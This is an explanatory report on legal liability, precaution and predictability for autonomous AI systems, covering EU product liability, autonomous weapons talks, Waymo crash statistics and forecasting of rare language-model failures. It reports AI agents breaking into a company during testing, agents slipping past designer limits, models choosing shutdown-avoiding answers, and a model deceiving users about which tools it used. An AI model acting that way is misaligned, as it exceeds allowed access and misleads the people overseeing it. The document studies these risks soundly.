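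The new rules also won't start on time everywhere. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the German parliament's vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law passed and will apply from 9 December. Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia are also ready, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), and Reed Smith adds Lithuania. But in late November Wolf Theiss still listed Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania as unfinished. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if its parliament passed it late. In late summer, Reed Smith had found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Northern Ireland is outside the EU but must also adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

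The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to fill some of the gaps. It would have kept the requirement of fault but helped victims obtain evidence and link a company's fault to what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to bring it back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, already provided a full rulebook. But a safety law mainly sets requirements for companies to meet beforehand, and does not provide compensation for people whom a system injures anyway.

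The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the act to also cover testing and development. That summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The product liability rules would not help Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim under them. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never placed the system on the market or put it into service, which may be true of a model still being tested.

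### Does liability make designers look harder?

In theory it should. Shavell argued in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) that people who must pay for all the harm they cause have the right incentive to find out about it. The delivery robots show why. Suppose again that the company is 99 per cent sure its robots have one collision per million trips, with a one per cent chance that the true rate is one in 10,000. On those odds the limiter is not worth its 200,000 euros a year. But a longer test might reveal the true rate. If the rate turned out to be the high one, the company would fit the limiter and avoid 3,650,000 euros' worth of harm, so the test is worth:

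0.01 × (3,650,000 − 200,000) = 34,500 euros

A company that pays for all harm will run any such test that costs less than this, but one that pays only for carelessness might skip it, since leaving out the limiter was reasonable given what it knew. It would lose in court only if the judges noticed the missing test and decided that a reasonable company would have run it.

The argument does not extend easily to defects that no existing test could reveal. Liability for the wheel dust would not have helped the company find a poison unknown to science, though it might have given the company a reason to fund toxicology or to try the material on a few robots first. Supporters of the development risk defence think these benefits are small compared with the loss of useful products that companies might hold back.

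Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested part of this in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), a study of American manufacturers. At low and moderate levels of expected liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. At very high levels, the effect reversed. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But not all research spending goes to safety, and the study did not count hazards found or injuries prevented.

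In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability discouraged innovation in medical implants in the United States. Around 1990, the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the Teflon. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by 36 per cent relative to other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of such materials from most of these suits.

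DuPont had no say in the design of the implants and earned almost nothing from them, so it had little reason to look for their hazards and a strong reason to leave the market. A company that supplies a small software component for other people's agents could be in a similar position. The Directive holds the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the whole product. It lets a small software firm agree with its customers that they will waive their right to recover compensation from it, but an injured person can still sue the firm directly.

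Shavell later doubted that product liability does much for widely sold goods. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), he and Mitchell Polinsky argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already push companies towards safety. They estimated that paying victims a dollar costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. This objection is serious where buyers are the people at risk, but it is weaker for pavement robots, because a pedestrian cannot punish the company by shopping elsewhere.

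### When looking creates evidence

Liability can also discourage a company from writing down what it finds. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), Viscusi gave mock jurors cases in which a carmaker either had or had not weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. Jurors tended to punish the company more severely if it had done the analysis, apparently because it seemed to have knowingly traded lives for money. A company that expects this reaction may discuss hazards vaguely instead of analyzing them in writing.

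Strict liability should reduce this problem, since victims no longer need the records to prove carelessness. The Directive also reduces what companies gain by staying ignorant of dangers. A company that never tested its robots cannot use the development risk defence if the best available science would have revealed the danger. If a company fails to keep logs required by law, its product is presumed to have been defective.

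The temptation to avoid testing remains, because an internal test might be the only proof that a defect was discoverable, and a claimant can now ask a court for it. Reed Smith warns that in many member states even the advice of a company's own lawyers is not protected from disclosure. A company that tests carefully may therefore give claimants their best evidence, while those suing a competitor that tested less would have to find an expert. One remedy would be to let claimants use such records to prove a defect but not to increase the award, unless the company found a serious danger and did nothing.

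### Harm too large to pay for

All these incentives depend on the designer being able to pay. A company worth one billion euros loses no more from a disaster that costs a trillion than from one that costs a billion, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger one. If the disaster destroyed the courts, the company would pay nothing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, and holding developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. He would also make them pay for catastrophes in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. Developers would have to carry insurance so that they could pay these awards.

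Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing ten trillion euros of harm. The expected harm is one billion euros. If courts expect ten smaller accidents from the same sort of failure, they could add 100 million euros to the damages in each. A developer who foresaw these added damages would have to take the catastrophe into account before release, even though nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe once it happened.

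Existing American law is an obstacle to Weil's proposal. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If one of the smaller accidents did a million euros' worth of harm, Weil's award would be a hundred times that. He recognises that courts might not accept such awards and that legislators may have to act.

Critics can also question how a court would arrive at the one-in-10,000 figure. Experts' estimates of such probabilities differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the award would vary in the same proportion. A more serious problem is that the plan works only if smaller accidents come first. If a system behaved well until it was able to do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to make its developer pay.

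Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes charging developers before any accident, which avoids that difficulty. The government would act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on the risk that surveyed experts, including the developers themselves, assigned to their systems. The fees would help fund safety research. They would still depend on guesses about the probability of a catastrophe, but a developer would have paid for the risk even if its first accident was catastrophic.

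## The view that control should not be delegated where effects cannot be anticipated

The fifth view is that people should not hand control to a machine at all when they cannot anticipate the effects. Damages, insurance and fees make a dangerous release more expensive, but a designer who can pay can still go ahead. The most demanding version of the fifth view concerns threats to humanity as a whole. More modest versions appear in a professional code of ethics and in proposals for weapons law.

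### When power outruns foresight

The philosopher Hans Jonas based his ethics on the gap between what people can do and what they can foresee. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972) describes how older moral codes dealt with people who lived near one another at the same time. Under those codes, nobody blamed a person for the remote effects of a well-meant and well-considered act. People had little power over distant events, so they did not need to know much about them.

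Jonas thought modern technology had removed this excuse. Its effects spread across the planet, build up over generations and are often irreversible. If responsibility extends as far as power, people who use such technology must find out what it will do far away and long afterwards, which makes knowledge "a prime duty". But they can never fully carry out this duty, because the science that lets them act advances faster than their ability to predict the results. Jonas thought the duty still holds, and that people must admit their ignorance and treat it as "a reason for responsible restraint".

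In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), Jonas added the rule that people should act on the worse forecast when the survival of humanity, or of whatever makes a life human, is at stake. He compared action to a wager. Almost everything we do puts someone else's interests at some risk, so banning all such risks would be absurd, but nobody may stake everything that other people have. Jonas made an exception for a leader who risks a nation's existence in war to escape something even worse, but not for the pursuit of progress, because humanity can survive without it.

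Jonas's view differs from Hand's way of weighing precautions. Suppose a machine would bring ten trillion euros of benefits but has a one-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. Under Hand's approach, someone who valued humanity's survival at a million trillion euros would release the machine, because the expected loss of one trillion euros is less than the benefits. Jonas would forbid its release however large the benefits were.

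One difficulty with the rule is that it does not specify how credible a forecast of catastrophe must be, and people can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any new technology. Dinneen writes in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014) that scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the foundation for the precautionary principle, which holds, roughly, that uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to put off guarding against it. The law professor Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle can rule out every option, including doing nothing. An AI system that might escape human control might also help stop a deadly pandemic, so building it and not building it both risk catastrophe. Jonas's exception for averting something worse would apply here, but using it would require comparing the two dangers, which the rule was meant to make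 unnecessary.

Past warnings are also hard to learn from. Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas as saying that people make a prophecy of doom "to avert its coming", so mocking them when things turn out well would be unjust. This is fair to people whose warnings worked, but the same defence is equally available to people whose warnings were groundless.

Few autonomous systems put everything at stake. Wiener's machine for launching nuclear weapons might end humanity, but a fleet of pavement robots cannot. Jonas's own examples in the 1972 essay were damage to the biosphere, longer lifespans, the control of behaviour by drugs or electrodes, and genetic engineering. He also applied his principle to public policy rather than to individuals, which raises the question of who would enforce the restraint. Some critics called him an eco-authoritarian because he considered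 whether only a tyranny could impose it. Dinneen replies that those passages were warnings, meant to persuade people to change before anyone forced them to.

### Decisions that a machine might make well

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected to some kinds of delegation even if the machine made no mistakes. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. To his alarm, some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do certain tasks, whether or not they can.

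Weizenbaum recalled that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and that McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point. In his view, even with better software, computers would not share the human experience that gives a judge's decision its meaning, and a defendant or a patient would still be owed respect and understanding from another person.

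Weizenbaum had a separate objection that does concern foresight. He thought people should not pursue an application that would clearly have irreversible side effects nobody could entirely foresee, unless it met a pressing need that they could not readily meet in another way. One of his examples was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen in on conversations. Speech recognition now also gives deaf people live captions, which many of them would call a pressing need.

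The philosopher James Moor replied in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) that whether to delegate a decision to a computer should depend on how competently the computer makes it. If a computer diagnoses an illness better than doctors do, insisting on a doctor harms patients. People can judge whether it does from evidence such as its record and an examination of how it reaches its decisions. Moor made one exception for our basic goals and values, which people must set themselves because they need them to judge whether a computer is deciding well.

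Moor's reply works well for medical diagnosis, since most patients care more about getting the right answer than about whether a human gives it. It is less convincing for prison sentences, since a defendant may reasonably want a person to listen to him before sentencing him, even if a program would choose the same sentence. By Moor's own test, though, designers have no grounds for delegating a decision to a system so new or unpredictable that nobody has evidence of its competence.

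### A condition in a professional code

The 2018 Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, includes a conditional form of this view. Under Section 2.5, members should evaluate systems thoroughly and take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, it "requires frequent reassessment of risk as the system evolves in use", and members should not deploy it without that reassessment.

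The code therefore lets designers release a system they do not fully understand, as long as they keep checking it. This is sensible if they can notice harm early and stop it. The delivery fleet normally averages one collision every two days. If an update raised the rate tenfold, there would be about five a day. At the old rate, a day with five or more would happen by chance only about once in 16 years, so the company should notice the problem within a day or two and could withdraw the update after perhaps five or ten collisions.

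Reassessment would be useless for a machine that launched nuclear weapons by mistake. The ACM's code does not distinguish between systems that reassessment can make safe enough and systems that it cannot, although "or it should not be deployed" only makes sense if some systems are of the second kind. The code also leaves "reliably predicted" and "frequent" undefined, and a company could review the risks every month without ever withdrawing a system. The code binds only the ACM's members, and its harshest penalty is expulsion.

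### Why the law of war needs foresight

Governments have come closest to adopting this view in the case of autonomous weapons. Once somebody activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One type of drone, for example, circles over an area until its sensors detect a radar, then dives into the radar. The person who launches the drone may not know which radar it will hit, or when.

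The law of armed conflict judges attackers largely by what they expected. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that "may be expected" from it would be excessive compared with the military advantage "anticipated". An attacker therefore has to forecast both before firing. The protocol also bans attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Countries that have joined it must check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it.

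Suppose a commander confirms that a military radar stands alone in a field, then sends a drone to search for the radar and strike it. The radar will probably still be alone if the drone strikes within ten minutes. After six hours, a bus full of refugees may have stopped beside it, and the drone may have no way to recognise a bus. A commander who cannot tell what the drone would do in that case cannot weigh the likely harm to civilians against the value of destroying the radar.

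The law does not require people to foresee every particular effect of a weapon. Gunners do not know exactly where each shell will land, but they know roughly how far shells scatter, so they can decide whether to fire near a village. The International Committee of the Red Cross applied similar reasoning in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It called on governments to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users could not sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest, it wanted limits on their targets, on the area and length of the operation, and on the places where armies use them, along with human supervision and a way to switch them off.

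The ban on targeting people is closer to Weizenbaum's argument than to the ACM's. The ICRC would object to letting a machine decide to kill someone even if the weapon were perfectly predictable, such as one that would kill every adult who crossed a certain line. Sparrow's argument that someone must answer for each death in war would also apply to such a weapon.

The US Department of Defense took a more permissive approach in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive does not require a person to approve each target. Designers must build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before use, realistic tests must show that the weapons work as expected, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapons must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended,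 and if they can't, they must break it off or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

These tests require the designer to anticipate consequences, and the limit on time and area directly addresses the case of the drone over the field. The word "appropriate" is the weak point, because the directive sets no fixed minimum for human judgement. A commander who approves a six-hour search once, at the start, has exercised some judgement, and that might be enough to comply.

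### Where the talks stood in November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions require consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states can block a decision. In 2023 the member states asked a group of experts to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

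In late October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the convention's members to begin negotiating. Løvold (2026) names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Support for a binding treaty was narrower. During the convention's review conference in Geneva in November, campaigners counted 98 states that backed one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

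The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will instead draw up an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. In Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws calls the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

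Russia's argument has some merit, because an attacker who launches a weapon without any idea what it will hit probably breaks existing law already. But that law leaves each army to decide how much predictability is enough, and outsiders rarely see the army's tests. A treaty could set common limits on time, area and targets, which would be easier to check.

The ICRC regretted the outcome. Three days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

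Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had meanwhile made a broader and vaguer commitment when they met in Shenzhen that month. On 20 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

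"Involved" could mean approving every strike or merely switching a weapon on. Even approving every strike would not guarantee foresight. An officer who accepts a program's targets without checking them is much like the busy doctor who accepts AI Clinician's doses. A weapon's effects can also be fairly predictable when no one approves each shot. Some warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for approval, because there may be only seconds to react, but their effects are easier to anticipate because they fire at fast objects approaching over open sea.

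### The cost of holding back

People may also die because a designer keeps a system off the market. Waymo's own figures suggest that its driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled what would happen if regulators let driverless cars onto the roads once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. In nearly all their scenarios, this saved more lives than waiting until the cars were 75 or 90 per cent safer, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

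The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a similar argument about weapons. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge, and a robot has neither motive. If robots could also reliably tell soldiers from civilians, an army that refused to use them might kill more civilians.

Both arguments assume that somebody already knows how well the machine performs. A car that is 10 per cent safer is one whose effects designers can anticipate, at least in total. The fifth view concerns machines for which they have no such figure. Still, abstaining can be the deadlier choice even then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delays by a city's human ambulance dispatchers cost 40 lives a year. A new program would probably reduce this to 20, but there is a one in ten chance that it has a hidden fault and that 100 people would die. The expected number of deaths is:

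0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28

A city that always acted on the worse forecast would keep its dispatchers and could expect 12 more deaths a year. Jonas's rule does not apply here, because the stakes are not total, but anyone who extends it to ordinary systems has to accept such results.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time smog and congestion were obvious, people had built suburbs and industries around the car.

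Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for this view, because designers often cannot learn a machine's effects without using it. If they must know the effects first, they may never be able to use it. Jonas also noticed that dangerous developments tend to look harmless when they are small, and argued for caution from the start. Collingridge drew the more practical conclusion that, since forecasts will often be wrong, people should choose technologies they can easily correct and avoid depending on a technology before they understand it.

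Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, and competition makes it harder. A company that holds back may lose customers to a less careful one, and an army may fear that its enemy will not hold back. An enemy can also jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so an army that insists on human approval may lose the use of the drone.

But societies do sometimes give up a technology. In 1995, members of the same weapons convention banned blinding lasers before they came into battlefield use. Armies had much less to lose from that ban than they would from giving up autonomous drones, so the example shows only that agreement is possible. Competition is a better reason to adopt common rules than to release dangerous machines, because a rule that binds every company leaves the careful one at less of a disadvantage.

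### Small trials and narrow limits

The ambulance example leaves out a third option. The city could try the program in one of its ten districts for three months and then either adopt it everywhere or go back to the dispatchers. If the trial reliably reveals the fault, perhaps from late ambulances rather than deaths, the first year looks like this:

| Choice | Deaths if the program is sound | Deaths if it is faulty | Expected deaths |
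|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dispatchers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Switch everywhere at once | 20 | 100 | 28 |
| Try one district first | 24.5 | 41.5 | 26.2 |

The trial does better on average than either alternative, and if the program is faulty, only one or two more people die than if the city had kept the dispatchers. This answers much of Collingridge's dilemma, because the city learns from real use while it can still reverse the decision. However, it has to keep the dispatchers employed and well practised so that it can go back to them.

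People in the trial district are still exposed to a risk they may not have chosen. Ibo van de Poel, in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), treats introducing such technologies as an experiment on society and sets conditions for it. Among other things, the people in charge should run the experiment only if they have no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, should contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, and must be able and willing to stop. He also asks them to inform the people exposed and to seek approval from democratically legitimate bodies. Under these conditions, a company could not choose a district just because its residents were the least likely to complain.

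Designers can also limit what a machine can do, which lets them anticipate the worst outcome without predicting the machine's choices. Halving a robot's top speed cuts the energy of its hardest possible impact by three quarters, whatever it has learned. An agent that can draft payments but not send them cannot empty an account by itself. The ICRC's limits on area and time similarly reduce the number of situations a weapon can encounter.

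For weapons, such limits matter more than trials, because an army cannot undo a strike that kills the wrong people. It can still test weapons on ranges and against simulated enemies, but a real enemy will try to deceive them in ways the testers did not think of.

A limit helps only if the machine cannot get around it. A mechanical governor on a delivery robot's motor is hard to bypass, but a software agent with internet access may find a way around its limits that its designers overlooked. If such a failure could be catastrophic, a small trial is not a safeguard, because the damage could spread beyond it. Designers would then have to show beforehand that the limits will hold, and Jonas's case for restraint is strongest when they cannot.

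## How far the behaviour of a deployed system can be predicted

A designer who promises that a limit will always hold needs a proof, but a weaker prediction is often sufficient. A company that runs delivery robots can estimate how many people they will hit in a year without proving anything about any single trip. It can also expect the robots to startle people without knowing how often. Proofs, estimates of rates and expectations about kinds of harm rest on different evidence, and a designer may have one without the others.

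### What a proof can cover

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on predicting what programs do, now known as Rice's theorem. If some programs have a certain behavioural property, such as never sending a payment, and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send a payment. Suppose one could. We could then take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its payments blocked, then sends one euro. The new program sends a payment if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

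The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. People can still prove things about one particular program, or about programs written in a restricted way. They can also build a checker that is sometimes too strict. For example, it might approve only programs that contain no payment command, and so reject some harmless programs that contain the command but never run it.

The delivery robots show how useful a narrow proof can be. Suppose a trained network requests a speed, and a separate line of code passes it to the motor:

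speed sent to motor = the smaller of (requested speed, 6 km/h)

The speed commanded by the code can never exceed 6 km/h, whatever the network outputs and whatever it learns later. The designer has proved this without predicting anything about the network. But the proof applies only to the code. On a steep ramp, the robot may roll faster than its motor is driving it, and even at 6 km/h it can still knock someone over.

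Proofs about the network itself are much harder. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. It used 45 small neural networks with 300 artificial neurons each. They proved that some of these networks would never give certain bad advice in certain situations, but they also found an input that made one network break a rule they were checking. They showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method can need exponentially more time as the network grows.

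Proving properties of a large language model is hard partly because the model has billions of adjustable numbers. Designers must also write a property as a formula before they can prove it. That is easy for "the speed never exceeds 6 km/h", but nobody knows how to do it for "the agent never misleads its user". At present, designers can prove properties mainly of the simple software around the model, such as a payment service that refuses any transfer above 100 euros.

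### What a clean record can show

Without a proof, a designer can run the machine many times and count its failures. If it never fails, the designer can work out how high the failure rate might plausibly be, but cannot conclude that it is zero.

Suppose the machine has the same chance of failing, p, on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is:

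(1 − p)^n

We then look for the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only five per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a test of n trials would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. This is not the same as a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what the designer had reason to believe before the test.

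The robot company's test of 10,000 trips without a collision shows only that the collision rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At 50,000 trips a day, that would allow up to 15 collisions a day, 30 times the actual number.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a company would need this many miles without a death:

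3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it applies only if the cars kill nobody. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would have to record about 96 deaths. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before selling them.

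### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo's cars have since driven almost as far as the 275 million miles, though with paying passengers rather than before release. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes that caused a serious injury or a death was 95 per cent lower.

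Waymo's crash record is strong evidence about the rate of crashes, and designers can also use it to find the remaining hazards. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, regardless of who is at fault.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, has independently checked an earlier part of the record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied between cities. In San Francisco the cars had 35 per cent fewer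 reportable crashes, while in Austin they had 4 per cent more, although the Austin sample was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. The cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies to the second point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 per cent. Waymo's own comparison still leaves out freeways, and none of its five main service areas gets much snow.

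Even 271 million miles of driving provide little evidence about deaths. At the rate for American drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have no deaths about five per cent of the time, and at most one about 20 per cent of the time. After a single death, even one that another driver caused, we therefore could not conclude that the fleet was safer. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and does not report them separately.

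The calculation also depends on the machine staying the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who says the argument from mileage assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo changes its software regularly and combines the miles from different versions. If a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes over the last ten million miles, the overall rate would rise by less than four per cent, which nobody would notice. To see the change, Waymo would have to look at those ten million miles separately, where it would find about 13 injury crashes instead of the expected seven.

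Another assumption is that failures are independent. A fleet's cars run much the same software, so a bad map update could make many of them fail on the same morning. Earlier miles cannot rule this out unless the fault could have appeared during them.

Calculating a crash rate also requires a record of the distance driven. American regulators make companies report the crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS could not work out a crash rate for any other company. The IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, makes clear that its findings about Waymo do not apply to those companies. As Matthias noted, even a good estimate does not guarantee what will happen on the next trip.

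### Forecasting answers that nobody has seen yet

People send language models billions of queries a day, so a failure too rare to show up in a test of a few thousand can still happen often after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from a small test by measuring how close the model comes to failing.

In one study, researchers mostly tested requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. For each of 19 substances, they had one model write 100,000 differently worded requests, then measured the chance that the model under test would give a particular harmful answer to each. A model that refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 usually looks safe if a tester asks only once, but it has a 0.1 per cent chance of complying each time.

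Next, they estimated how this chance grows as requests become rarer and more effective. They converted each chance p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the most effective requests, this score rises by about the same amount each time the requests become ten times rarer. So they fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extended it to the number of requests expected after release.

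An invented example shows what the line implies. In this case, −ln p halves with each step, from 8 to 4, 2 and 1:

| How rare a request this effective is | Chance of a harmful answer | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | Forecast |

A tester who sent each of 1,000 requests once would probably see only refusals. But the forecast shows that 100,000 requests would probably include one that works more than a third of the time, so the designer can strengthen the model's defences before anyone finds that request.

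When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single most effective request, the forecast was too low about a third of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They also had some success in forecasting which standing instructions would make a model select power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers, although only in multiple-choice questions.

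An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is better than none, but it is too coarse for many decisions. The robots' speed limiter is worth its cost above 100 collisions a year. If the company expected 182 and could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the true number might be anywhere from 18 to 1,820, so the company could not use the estimate to decide whether to fit the limiter.

The method also assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests, which will not be true of attackers who learn from each refusal. The forecast depends on only ten scores, so an unlucky sample can distort it. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to hundreds of thousands of requests, not billions. Most importantly, somebody must choose the behaviour to measure, so a designer cannot use this method to forecast a kind of harm they have never thought of.

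### Rehearsing a release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the new model had used. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast.

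The rehearsal was tested on several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. In 84 per cent of cases where the rate of some misbehaviour later changed by at least half, the rehearsal had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.75.

Some of this success was easy, because a new model often behaves much like the last one. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, though they were more useful for the kinds of misbehaviour that changed most. The worst error concerned what Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors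 to differences between the software used in the rehearsal and the software that served users. Engineers may be able to fix these differences.

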